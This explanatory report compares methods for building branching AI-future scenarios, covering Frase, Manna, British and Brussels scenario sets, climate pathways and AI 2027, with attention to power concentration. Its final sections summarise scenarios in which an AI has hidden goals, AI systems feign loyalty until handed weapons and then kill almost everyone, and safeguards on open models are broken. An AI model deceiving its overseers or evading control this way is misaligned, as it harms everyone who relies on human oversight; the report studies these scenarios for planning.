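# Branching scenarios for AI futures: what decides between shared abundance and concentrated power

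## What is a branching scenario, and which outcomes does it separate?

A scenario is a coherent account of how the future could unfold. People write scenarios to prepare for a range of futures, so a scenario can be useful without being the most likely course of events. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to the 1950s, when people used it for military planning, public policy and company strategy. The paper reviews 59 computing papers from the previous decade that used scenarios. Of these, 21 dealt mainly with AI, and all but one of those appeared in 2022 or later.

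A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability. For example, *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 problem profile by the researcher Rose Hadshar for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047. Such numbers can be unreliable. In the same survey, the 50% date for automating all human occupations was 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so it is hard to see how both dates could be good estimates.

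Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI strategy, recommends using scenarios alongside forecasts, partly because answers to forecasting questions change a lot with the wording. Another reason is that subject experts and forecasters with strong records debated the risks of AI for months in a tournament and still did not converge. A planner who uses scenarios asks how a policy would fare in each of several futures. Convergence Analysis concedes that most policies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, and then somebody has to judge which scenarios are more likely.

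Barnett and colleagues describe a common way to sort scenarios by the question they answer: what will happen (predictive), what can happen (explorative), or how to reach a chosen target (normative). Branching scenarios about AI are mostly explorative, though readers can often easily tell which ending the writer prefers. Barnett and colleagues quote one scholar who goes further and calls scenarios "always selective and political".

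A branching scenario consists of two or more accounts that share a beginning and then diverge after an event or decision called the branch point. *AI 2027*, a 2025 story with two endings, is an example. Writers tend to build branches around a critical uncertainty, which is a factor that greatly affects the outcome and whose course nobody knows. The number of people who will turn 70 in 2040 matters a lot to a pension fund, but it isn't a critical uncertainty because those people are already alive and an actuary can count them. How a future parliament will tax the income from AI is a critical uncertainty, and it is also a choice for that parliament. Convergence Analysis makes the general point that one actor can change a condition that is fixed for another.

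The scenarios in this report all assume transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Holding the technology constant lets a writer ask what else would have to differ for one society to end in broad plenty and another in rule by a few.

### Plenty and control are separate questions

Abundance and domination lie on separate axes rather than at opposite ends of one. The first axis is material plenty, or how much ordinary people can consume, and the second is the spread of control, or how many people have a real say in the decisions that bind everyone.

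If material plenty and the spread of control are both high, the result is shared abundance, with income and political influence widely held. If goods are scarce but control is widely shared, the society has to ration them, and its members argue about the rations as equals. If both are low, most people are poor and cannot change that. If goods are plentiful but few people hold control, most people live well but have no say in how society is run.

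Hadshar described that corner in an interview with 80,000 Hours. She imagines a United States in which elections continue, but small groups inside the parties pick the candidates with the help of AI systems biased towards the companies that run them. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete over who will offer the best state handouts, and voters accept this arrangement because they are getting richer. A handful of people decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else reads and believes.

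Hadshar objects to such a life, even for people content with it, partly because a small group with similar backgrounds will make worse decisions than a society that deliberates, and partly because the group may turn to oppression. Her account of how power works suggests a further problem. Today people can bargain by withholding their labour, which nobody can confiscate. Once machines do all the valuable work, most people will have nothing left to bargain with, and they will stay comfortable only as long as the people in charge choose to provide for them.

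"Concentrated power" means that a small group can impose its will on everyone else, however materially comfortable people are.

### Frase's "Four Futures"

Peter Frase, an editor at the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*, published the essay *Four Futures* there in 2011 and expanded it into a book in 2016. He assumes that automation will continue until the economy needs no human labour, and sets aside the old question of how to organise work without bosses.

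The scenarios then differ in two ways. The material difference is whether energy and raw materials are plentiful enough, and the Earth robust enough, for everyone to live well. The political difference is whether people share wealth as equals or an elite controls access to it. Combining the two possibilities for each gives four societies.

Frase calls a future of abundance and equality "communism", meaning Marx's distant goal rather than the Soviet state. His model is *Star Trek*, where replicators make any object on request. People still work, but only at things they find worth doing. They also still compete for esteem, but no single form of status brings all the others, as money now tends to.

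Abundance with hierarchy gives rentism, in which the replicators exist but the law stops people from using them freely. A company licenses the machine, and users owe a fee to the pattern's owner for each object they make. Frase sees a flaw in this arrangement, because people need money to pay the fees and automation has removed most of the ways to earn it. Some jobs would survive in design, marketing, litigation and what he calls guard labour (enforcing property claims), but machines could take over much of this work too. The owners as a class would then gain from taxing themselves to give their customers an income, but each owner would prefer that the others paid.

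Frase calls the future in which resources are scarce and people are equal socialism. People don't have to work, but they can't consume without limit, so a government has to plan consumption. In his version, everyone receives a wage as a right and uses it to buy permits for a certain amount of energy and materials. People may trade these permits. Political conflict continues, for instance between those who want more now and those who want to protect the environment for later.

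Scarcity with hierarchy leads to exterminism, the darkest of Frase's four futures. Frase argues that owners and workers under capitalism fight over the proceeds but need each other. With robots, the owners no longer need the workers. A rich minority could buy off the poor majority, but that would use up scarce resources and invite further demands. It could withdraw behind walls and drones, but it would still fear the people outside. Frase thinks the logical endpoint is mass killing or, as he told Truthout in *Futures Shaped by Automation and Catastrophe*, leaving people to die of neglect.

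Frase does not offer any of this as prediction. His approach in the book is "deliberately hyperbolic", a phrase the P2P Foundation quotes, and he says in the essay that both of his oppositions are scales with many points in between. The reviewer Szetela observes that Frase has no interest in which future is likelier, and complains that he spends little time on the kinds of struggle that might bring the better ones about. The lack of attention to struggle is a real gap. Frase told the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German political foundation, that "political struggles ultimately make the decision", but his grid cannot show this because the political axis is one of his assumptions. The essay does support the weaker but still useful claim that full automation by itself is compatible with all four societies.

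Frase's grid also differs from the two outcome axes above because his "abundance" refers to what machines and nature could supply. People in a rentist society might be poor amid that abundance if the fees are high and nobody gives them an income, or comfortable if the owners agree to pay them one. In the second case, rentism comes close to the society Hadshar describes.

### "Manna": the same robots with different owners

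Marshall Brain, who founded the website HowStuffWorks, told a story of this kind in his 2003 short novel *Manna*. The title is the name of a computer system that manages workers and later helps to replace them. In a 2014 review for Basic Income News, Karl Widerquist called the book essentially a thought experiment about two ways a society might react when machines replace nearly all human labour.

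In the American half of Brain's story, the government houses the unemployed in windowless blocks of cheap fired clay. Each block holds 76,800 people, in rooms of five feet by ten, and the authorities have begun to double the number. The food is decent and the robots are polite. Residents may go for walks, but a robot tells them to turn round when they reach a certain distance from the building, and anyone who refuses wakes up back in bed. Elections still take place, but only candidates backed by the rich can get on the ballot. Cameras and microphones cover nearly all public space, so the police arrest people before they can protest.

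The narrator escapes to Australia, where Eric Renson has set up a company and sold a billion shares at $1,000 each. Each person can use only one share. The company bought land, mines and factories, and its robots work for the shareholders. Each shareholder receives 1,000 credits a week, without having to earn them, to spend on whatever the robots can make.

Brain attributes the contrast to ownership. In America a few people own the land and the machines, and everybody else is at their mercy. But the story doesn't isolate the effect of ownership, because the two countries differ in other ways too. Australia runs on sun and wind and recycles everything, and its government was willing to sell 1.5 million square miles to a newcomer. Equal ownership also doesn't settle who is in control. Newcomers must accept Renson's nine principles, one of which abolishes anonymity, and the system logs their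 path when they walk to a park. A reader could rate Brain's Australia very high on plenty and still be unsure how widely control is shared.

### Extreme power concentration, and how to recognise it

Much power is already concentrated, so a useful definition of AI-driven concentration has to say what AI would add. Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs offer one in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Following the sociologist Max Weber, they define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Extreme AI-driven concentration must then meet three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire economic, political or military power, or power over what people believe. The holders must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people. And the arrangement must become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or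 reverse it.

Each part of the definition excludes something. A dictatorship that owes nothing to AI falls outside it, however cruel. The definition also excludes an AI company that grows enormously rich while voters and courts can still overrule it, and a seizure of power that the army reverses within a month. It has no condition about material comfort, so Hadshar's well-fed electorate could still meet it. Entrenchment is the hardest part to apply, because outsiders mostly learn that an order is irreversible only after attempts to reverse it have failed.

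Some measures are available earlier, such as the labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. The capital share is the part that goes to owners of assets. If machines replace workers, the labour share should fall. It is a useful sign of how far automation has gone, but it can't be used to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. In *Manna*, hardly anyone earns a wage in either the prison blocks or the paradise, so the labour share is close to zero in both.

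Shares of wealth separate those two societies because they show who owns the machines. Today, according to 80,000 Hours, the three richest men have around $1 trillion between them, and no company earns as much as 1% of world output. But wealth shares could mislead, since a population might own a generous fund on paper and have no say over who runs it. Counting elections has the same weakness, because the comfortable but powerless society still holds them.

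The remaining measure is the number of people whose consent a ruler or an owner needs. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have always depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn on them, and below those on soldiers, workers and taxpayers. Large projects have also depended on many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Not everyone on a payroll has a veto, so a better test than headcount is how many people would have to refuse a given order before it failed. No standard statistic measures this, but the number of people whose consent is needed comes closest to what "concentrated" means, and it is the number that AI workers could shrink most.

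### Four candidate causes

Between them, Frase and Brain identify four factors that might lead societies with the same machines to different outcomes. Ownership is the legal claim to AI systems, computing hardware and the income they earn. In a passage of his book quoted by the New Statesman, Frase writes that who benefits from automation depends on "who owns" the robots. Institutions are the laws, courts, elections, agencies and customs that constrain those who hold power. Energy determines how much the machines can produce and is a large part of what Frase means by abundance. Legitimacy is the belief, among the people affected by power, that those who hold it gained it and use it rightfully. Frase thinks rentism would last only while most people believed this.

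The technology may decide the outcome instead of these four, a serious possibility that needs testing. 80,000 Hours concedes that without runaway self-improvement by AI systems, other developers may catch up with the leader, and competition may make strong models widely available. If one developer does pull far ahead, it might be able to ignore the owners, courts and voters who were supposed to restrain it.

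## How are the branches of an AI scenario set chosen?

If ownership, institutions, energy and legitimacy each had only two possible states, there would be 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 societies to describe, and few readers would get through 16 stories. Frase wrote four and Brain wrote two. A scenario set leaves out most of the futures that the variables allow, so the method of choosing which to include matters. Two common methods are the two-axis matrix and morphological analysis.

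### The two-axis matrix

The matrix comes from the planning tradition at the oil company Shell. Pierre Wack, who ran scenario planning there, explained the thinking behind it in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985. He separated what was already settled about the future, which he called predetermined, from what was uncertain. Peter Schwartz, who took over from Wack at Shell, set out a procedure for other organisations in his 1991 book *The Art of the Long View*.

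The planners start with a decision, such as whether a country should build its own data centres. They list the forces that could affect how the decision turns out, set aside those whose course is already settled, and rank the rest by importance and uncertainty. The top two become the axes. Each axis has two ends that are far apart but still believable, so crossing the axes gives four corners. The planners then write a story about how the world reaches each corner and consider how the decision would turn out there. Frase's grid also has two axes and four corners, but he chose his axes by argument and had no particular decision in mind.

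The OECD (2024), an organisation of mostly rich democracies, used a matrix to think about the global governance of AI. One axis was safety and responsibility, and the other was inclusion and access. The world achieves both in the ideal scenario, one at the expense of the other in two more, and neither in the worst. Since both axes run from bad to good, one corner must be the best and another the worst. That makes the stakes easy to explain, but readers learn nothing surprising about which future to prefer. The OECD treated competitive markets and the balance of global power as themes to discuss in every scenario, so neither determines which corner a scenario falls in.

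A matrix is easy to remember, and a group can draw one in an afternoon, but it leaves everything except the two axes up to the writer. If the axes are ownership (broad or narrow) and energy (plentiful or scarce), the writer still has to decide what happens to courts and elections in each corner. If the writer happens to put healthy elections in both corners with broad ownership, readers may credit ownership with results that the elections produced. *Manna* has the same problem.

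### Morphological analysis and the explosion of combinations

Morphological analysis can handle more variables. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed it in the 1940s, and planners now use it for problems that are hard to quantify. The analyst lists the variables and a few possible states for each, then forms every combination that takes one state from each variable. The analyst then compares the states two at a time and removes every combination that contains a pair that can't occur together.

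For example, one variable might be how capable AI is, and another how many jobs it replaces. An analyst who thinks weak AI can't replace most jobs would delete every future that has both weak AI and most jobs replaced. If every variable has two states, ruling out one pair removes a quarter of the combinations. The analyst then picks a few of the remaining combinations to write up.

The number of possible combinations is the product of the number of states each variable can take, so it grows quickly as variables are added. Each yes-or-no variable doubles the total, so *k* of them give 2^*k* combinations, and a variable with more than two states increases the total even more. The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) describes the world in 2040 using 11 variables with 45 states in total, which give 4.05 million possible worlds.

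Comparing states in pairs makes numbers like this manageable, because *k* yes-or-no variables produce only 2*k*(*k* − 1) pairs to judge. With five variables, that is 40 pairs for 32 combinations, so the shortcut saves no work, but with nine it is 144 pairs for 512 combinations. The Cascade Institute's 45 states can form at most 920 pairs. Its researchers also used cross-impact balance, which adds up the influences between states, to find the very few worlds that could last. Pairwise checking can miss sets of three states that are compatible two at a time but impossible together, so a careful analyst checks some triplets too.

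Analysts can also limit the number of combinations before forming any. They can merge related variables, allow each variable only two states, or fix a variable whose value everyone using the scenarios will take for granted.

Convergence Analysis builds its scenarios from "strategic parameters", features of the world that help determine the outcome and distinguish one scenario from another. Examples are when transformative AI arrives and how fast progress is around that time. Each scenario is a set of values for these parameters. The list stays short because it leaves out features that make no difference to what anyone should do, even if they are interesting. But the right list depends on who is asking. A group that worries mainly about human extinction will choose different parameters from a finance ministry that wants to know where its tax revenue will come from.

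### The British government's scenarios

British officials combined morphological analysis with expert workshops to build the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). They developed the set quickly in 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit that November, and consulted more than 70 experts. They grouped 27 specific uncertainties into five broad ones: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; the level and distribution of use; and geopolitics.

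For each of the five uncertainties, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. They compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that looked particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. The experts then voted, and the team kept the five that seemed diverse and interesting enough. The Government Office for Science concedes that two outcomes per uncertainty is an unrealistic simplification, but says it added the complexity back when it wrote the narratives.

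The eight futures that lost the vote had already passed the coherence test. An expert could reasonably vote against a future for being dull or for resembling another one, but neither fault makes it less likely to happen. The team also deliberately left out any largely benign future, because it had decided to keep new British policy out of the scenarios and most of the experts thought good outcomes would require policy.

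The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, has six uncertainties. The team took job losses out of the uncertainty about use, because how widely people use AI is a different question from how it affects employment. Two outcomes for each uncertainty would give 64 combinations, but the set still contains five scenarios, and four of them have a clear predecessor in the 2023 set. So the 2023 vote still strongly influences which futures British officials consider.

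Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. A high distribution score means many companies and countries compete at the frontier and the best systems are affordable. A high displacement score means AI mostly replaces workers.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
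| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(These are the scores in the narratives. An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for distribution.)

In Slow Burn, progress slows and AI adds little to growth. Most of the small gains go to well-resourced digital firms and to users, who benefit from a price war between developers. Workers who lose their jobs often take large pay cuts in their next ones.

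Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, nearly catch up with proprietary ones. Businesses can adapt them at minimal cost, start-ups disrupt established markets, and medium-sized countries depend less on the United States. The leading developers lose much of their value. China gains influence as the main supplier outside the United States and Europe. Even in this scenario, the Government Office for Science expects the winners of the 2030s to be owners of capital and people in jobs close to AI.

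Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, and the team describes their AI in almost the same words. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, many new jobs appear, and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. In Transformation Economy, most users rely on systems from two American companies, and AI is much cheaper than a human worker. Only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones. A minority of skilled professionals and asset owners take the gains, and much of the profit goes abroad.

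In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly every cognitive task. A partnership between the American government and the leading companies controls the best systems. The economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom, and asset owners receive a rising share of national income. The leading AI system has hidden goals and runs critical infrastructure, so the partnership may not keep control for long.

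Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy come closest to a comparison of two societies with equally capable AI. They show that the authors think such AI could either raise most wages or push unemployment to recession levels. But the two scenarios differ on all five other scores, so a reader can't tell which difference protects workers. One of those scores is for worker displacement itself, so the team decided much of the outcome when it chose whether AI would mainly help workers or replace them.

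None of the five scenarios combines highly capable AI with wide distribution. Open Frontier is the only one with a distribution score above 3, and its capability score is 1. The Government Office for Science links high capability to narrow distribution because fast progress probably requires vast amounts of data and computing hardware, which only the largest companies can afford. But it also reports that the gap between open and closed models has shrunk despite rapid progress, and that an open-weight model now matches a given closed model about three months later.

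The 2023 set did include the missing case, in a scenario called Unpredictable Advanced AI. In it, open-source developers combined several narrow systems into highly capable agents and surprised the large laboratories, which took weeks to catch up. The 2026 team merged that scenario into Take-Off, where the notable developers have stopped releasing open-weight models.

The omission affects people who use the set. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning, it assumed high capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This was a sensible way to narrow the set, but it left the department without a scenario in which many actors have advanced AI.

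### The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, presents five scenarios for the transition to advanced AI. The centre has published a detailed account of how it built the scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025.

The team first identified 25 parameters that could change important decisions, such as where to invest billions or what to put in a treaty. To find parameters that were as independent of one another as possible, it then set aside those it considered upstream, meaning they mattered mainly because they influenced other parameters, and those it considered downstream, meaning they mostly followed from others. Nine were left, each with a yes-or-no definition.

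Four of the nine questions are about the technology: whether AI agents can do common office tasks, whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, whether developers know how to keep very capable systems aligned with their goals, and whether guardrails prevent large-scale misuse. Three are about who has the technology: whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival, whether any developer is at least a year ahead of all the others, and whether anyone has released a very large open-weight model. The last two are whether the American and Chinese governments are in an all-out race, and whether at least 20 countries and regions have signed a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful AI.

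Nine yes-or-no parameters give 512 combinations. The Centre for Future Generations looked at pairs and triplets of values and discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It describes four such cases:

- An arms race without automated AI research. The team thought governments would not treat AI as such an urgent matter of national security if AI weren't speeding up its own development.
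- A developer a year ahead of everyone else, together with an American lead over China of less than a year, unless there is a multilateral agreement. If the front-runner is an American company, this is a plain contradiction.
- Unsolved alignment without automated AI research, because less capable systems make the alignment problem less pressing.
- Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse.

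Applied literally, these four rules would still leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The team reduced these to about ten, mainly by judgement. It grouped similar futures around a central story, such as a close race between the United States and China with no treaty, and asked whether changing another parameter would make a meaningful difference to that story. If not, it merged the variation into another scenario.

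The result was ten draft narratives. Some had the same early years, so the authors gave them the same opening text up to the event that separated them, which became the branch point. The branching structure therefore came out of the drafting. Twenty experts from outside industry then commented on the drafts. The team had originally assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some of the feedback suggested that rival powers might instead settle into a long and hostile peace, so the team gave the arms race two endings.

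The published set has five scenarios with two endings each. The Plateau ends in A Bright Winter or in Decentralised Mayhem, where cyber incidents disrupt development. Big AI, in which a few private companies keep the lead, ends in The Agent Economy or Silicon Blackmail. Diplomacy ends in Licensed Utopia or Unstable Pause. Arms Race ends in Hot War, after an invasion of Taiwan, or in the long standoff suggested in the feedback. Take-off ends in Loss of Control or in a world with many developers in different countries. The team revised that last ending after Chinese companies such as DeepSeek released competitive open-weight models.

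In the Centre for Future Generations' estimates, the automation of AI research follows the same course in the Diplomacy and Arms Race scenarios until 2027. Then, in Arms Race, a state-backed training run produces a leap, while in Diplomacy an incident called the Nova Breach interrupts progress. The scenarios start with similar AI systems, but what governments do with them soon changes the systems too, so it is hard to hold the technology constant in a story that runs for several years.

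### How the selection shapes the answer

The Centre is open about why it dropped worlds with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. It considered them plausible. It left them out because misuse seemed more relevant to policy, and because it wanted a manageable number of scenarios. (The code printed next to this rule has the guardrails set to 0, which looks like a slip, since that describes the worlds with misuse that the Centre kept.)

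Large-scale misuse here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in economic damage or a shift of more than 3% in election results. After the pruning, every remaining combination with a powerful open-weight model also has guardrails too weak to rule out harm on that scale. Someone who studied only those combinations could easily conclude that open models always bring disaster.

The Centre's reason can also be challenged on its own terms, because harmless futures can be relevant to policy. A government considering a ban on open-weight models needs to know what people would lose under the ban if no catastrophe were coming. To work that out, it needs a scenario in which the models are open and misuse stays small.

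The two teams also disagree about whether job losses need a separate parameter. The Centre defines job loss as a rise of at least five percentage points in American unemployment because of AI, and classed it as downstream because it depends largely on how autonomous AI systems are. If that is right, two societies with the same AI should lose about the same number of jobs. The British team made job displacement a separate uncertainty and scored it differently in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, although AI is equally capable in both. Its evidence includes factors that vary between countries, such as regulation and whether customers prefer to deal with a person. The British approach is better for studying what politics can change, but it produces more combinations.

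The Centre dropped public opinion from its core list for the opposite reason. It classed a public backlash as upstream, because a backlash would matter mainly by making a treaty more likely or by ending the growth of AI models. It defined a backlash as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to stop AI progress completely, which excludes a smaller loss of public trust or one confined to a single country.

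Ownership barely appears in either exercise. The Centre's published lists give 22 of its 25 parameters, and none of the 22 describes who owns AI systems or who receives the income from them. A writer could still include broad ownership in an ending, but no step in the method would lead to it.

The British team began with a question about ownership. In 2023 it opened its notes on "Ownership, access and constraints" with "Who owns systems?", and in the summary in the web version, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, it asked who controls them. In 2026 the team renamed this uncertainty "Distribution and model access" to make its meaning clearer, and moved the constraints under capability. It now asks how concentrated frontier development is, how long a lead lasts, and how expensive and accessible AI will be.

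The change of name probably made little practical difference. On the 2023 scale, the alternative to ownership by big technology companies was ownership by a larger number of start-ups and open-source developers. AI "Wild West" had the widest range of owners, including authoritarian states. In the 2026 set, the owners are a few American companies in some scenarios and a more competitive group of American, European and Chinese companies in Open Frontier. In Take-Off, they are a public-private partnership in the United States and the state in China. None of the five scenarios gives ordinary people a substantial share of the AI industry or a dividend from it.

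This isn't evidence that broad ownership is unlikely. Neither team assigned probabilities to its scenarios, so counting how many end badly doesn't produce a forecast. The British team also assumes in every scenario that no major redistribution, such as a universal basic income, has changed the course of events. To test Brain's claim that ownership caused the difference between his two countries, a team would have to include ownership as a separate variable, with citizen ownership as one possible state.

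## How can a scenario handle outcomes that depend on political choices?

A finance ministry that asks who will own AI companies in 2040 is asking partly about its own decisions, since it can tax those companies, buy shares in them or leave them alone. A town planning its flood defences, by contrast, can treat rainfall as given, because the council's decisions won't change how much rain falls.

If scenario writers assume that a ministry's favourite policy will succeed, nobody can use the scenario to test that policy. If they assume that the ministry will do nothing, readers may think the outcome is inevitable. The reader's position also matters, because a senator in Washington can help decide American AI law, while a minister in Nairobi has almost no influence over it.

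Scenario writers have handled political choices in four ways. Some leave out the reader's own policies, some put the choices at the branch points, some start from an outcome they want and work out how to reach it, and some bring people together to play the decision-makers.

### Leaving the policy out

A policy-free scenario leaves out the policies of the people who will use it. The Government Office for Science wrote its AI scenarios this way so that British departments could test their own proposals against them. Suppose the Treasury is considering a higher tax on the profits AI companies earn in Britain. In the Augmented Growth scenario, wages are rising, so the Treasury could probably manage without the money. In the Transformation Economy scenario, unemployment is high, but much of the profit goes abroad, where a British tax may not reach it. So the tax could raise the least money in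 the scenario where the government needs it most. The Treasury would not learn this from a scenario that assumed the tax already worked.

The drawback of leaving out policy is that the scenario becomes harder to believe the longer it runs, because governments react to events. If unemployment rose to recession levels, ministers would do something. Such scenarios also tend to be bleak, as the British set of 2023 was. A reader could conclude that AI ends badly whatever governments do, when the writers only assumed that the British government wouldn't act. Other governments still act in those scenarios, and in Take-Off the American government partners with the leading companies.

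Climate researchers use a more careful version of the method. Their Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) describe five ways population, education, technology and the economy could develop up to 2100. Brian O'Neill, Elmar Kriegler and the framework's other designers kept new climate policy out of the pathways and put it in a separate set of assumptions about how soon countries act, how many take part and which policy instruments they use.

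A modelling team starts with one pathway, such as SSP3, in which countries turn inward and cooperate little. It calculates the emissions if nobody adopts any new climate policy. Then it adds policy assumptions and a climate target, and looks for the cheapest way to meet it. Because the policy is separate from the pathway, the team can try the same target in every pathway. Keywan Riahi and colleagues reported results from six such models in 2017. None of the models could meet the study's strictest target, which would hold warming to about 2°C, under SSP3, but they could under SSP1, where countries cooperate and use resources sparingly.

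SSP4 describes a world of concentrated power, in which a small political and business elite controls most of the wealth and makes most of the decisions, while the majority falls behind in rich and poor countries alike. O'Neill and colleagues judged that cutting emissions would be fairly easy, because the elite has advanced technology and can act quickly. Protecting people from climate change would be hard, because most of them are poor and have little influence. The same distribution of power can therefore help with one goal and hinder another, and a planner who looked only at emissions would rate SSP4 quite highly.

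The separation isn't perfect, because the pathways leave out climate policy but include policies on schooling and trade, which also affect emissions. They also leave out the damage from climate change, so in SSP5 the economy grows rapidly on fossil fuels for most of a century with no harm from the extra heat.

Drawing the line would be harder still for AI. A writer could put the cost and capability of AI systems in the background and taxes in the policy layer. But a law on who may own the largest data centres would affect how fast AI improves as well as who receives the income, so it belongs in both.

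### Putting choices at the branch points

In 1991 apartheid was ending in South Africa and nobody knew what would replace it. Pieter le Roux of the University of the Western Cape brought together 22 people, including politicians from the African National Congress (ANC), trade unionists, academics and businessmen, at the Mont Fleur conference centre near Stellenbosch. Adam Kahane of Shell led the discussions, which continued into 1992. The group asked what the country might be like in 2002, and arranged its answers as a tree of three questions:

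- Will the negotiations lead to a settlement? If not, the result is Ostrich, in which the white government buries its head in the sand and tries to avoid majority rule.
- Will the transition be quick and decisive? If not, the result is Lame Duck. A weak coalition tries to please everyone and satisfies nobody, and investors wait to see what happens.
- Will the new government's economic policies be sustainable? If not, the result is Icarus. A popular government spends heavily, and the economy booms for a short time and then crashes, which hurts the poor people the government meant to help.

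If the answer is yes all three times, the country reaches Flight of the Flamingos, in which everyone rises slowly and together.

The Mont Fleur tree has three yes-or-no questions but only four endings, because each question comes up only after a yes to the one before. Three independent questions would give eight combinations. A chain of *k* such questions has *k* + 1 endings instead of 2^*k*, so the group could keep every ending and still present them all to the country in a newspaper supplement. But the chain leaves out mixed cases, such as a government with both a slow transition and reckless economic policies.

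The tree made clear who would be responsible for which outcome. Ostrich was a warning to the white government and Icarus to the ANC. President F. W. de Klerk reportedly responded that he was not an ostrich. Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni, two members of the group, later became finance minister and central bank governor under a government that kept its budgets tight. Icarus may have helped persuade them, but lenders and investors were pressing for the same policies, so it's hard to say how much difference the workshops made.

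The third question also contained a hidden judgement. In *Elite Transition* (2000), the political economist Patrick Bond criticised scenario exercises of this period as part of a bargain between ANC leaders and business. Someone who shares his view would say that the Mont Fleur group presented a political dispute as a fact about economics by treating cautious budgets as the only sustainable kind. A writer who asks whether a society will "tax AI sensibly" would be doing the same thing.

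*Branch Points* (1997), by Gilberto Gallopín, Paul Raskin and colleagues, applied the idea of choice to the whole world. The authors belonged to the Global Scenario Group, an international team that studied development and the environment. They described three broad directions, each with two variants. In Conventional Worlds, today's institutions and values last, with or without strong reforms to protect the environment and reduce poverty. In Barbarization, problems overwhelm those institutions, leading either to general collapse or to Fortress World, where an elite protects itself in enclaves and controls the poor majority outside. In Great Transitions, people change what they value and build either small self-reliant communities or a fairer global civilisation.

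The subtitle of *Branch Points* is *Global Scenarios and Human Choice*, but it is difficult to say who chooses. Its Barbarization scenario results from billions of separate decisions, most of them by people who want something else. In the Mont Fleur scenarios, a particular group of people could change the answer to each question by acting differently, and several of those people took part in the exercise. The Global Scenario Group's directions are better for thinking about slow changes in values, but they suggest far fewer actions that a finance minister could take.

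Some branch points depend on a technical result rather than a choice. In *The future of AI*, the web edition of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, the Plateau story divides when a fictional company, FrontierAI, finishes a training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains, investors leave and AI becomes a cheap and useful tool. In the other, the run succeeds, and a rival called OmniAI releases the weights of a similar system a few months later. A research collective then breaks the safeguards, and hackers use the uncensored versions.

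Decision trees mark decisions with squares and chance events with circles, and writers of AI scenarios would help their readers by marking the same difference. The outcome of FrontierAI's training run is a chance event, because no minister can choose whether it succeeds. OmniAI's release is OmniAI's decision, and leaving open models unrestricted is a decision made by governments. Each actor's decisions are chance events to everyone else. A government can prepare for chance events, but it has to take a position on the decisions it makes itself.

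### "AI 2027" and the committee's decision

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Most of it is a forecast written as a story. Kokotajlo told the legal affairs site Lawfare in August 2026 that at each step the team wrote down what it thought was most likely to happen next. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates AI research during 2027 and soon has systems far more capable than its own staff. Its researchers then find evidence that the newest system, Agent-4, is working against them, and somebody leaks it to the press. A small committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

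In the race ending, the committee carries on because a Chinese competitor is only months behind. The AI systems pretend to be loyal until people have given them factories, robots and weapons, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone. The humans who thought they were in charge had lost control well before they noticed, and the AI systems hold all the power.

In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4. TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025) describes the steps that follow. The United States pools its computing power and places outside overseers in OpenBrain. The company returns to designs whose reasoning humans can read, and outside researchers join the work on alignment. They produce a superintelligence, an AI system better than the best humans at everything, that is loyal to the committee. China's superintelligence is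 weaker and is not loyal to its makers. The Americans offer China resources in space in return for cooperation. OpenBrain eventually releases its system to the public, and the economy grows rapidly.

Most people do well in the slowdown ending, but the committee controls the system that everything depends on. Those people cannot overrule the committee, so their safety depends on its members' restraint. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, describe the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. That seems fair, since the slowdown ending gives most people plenty but little control.

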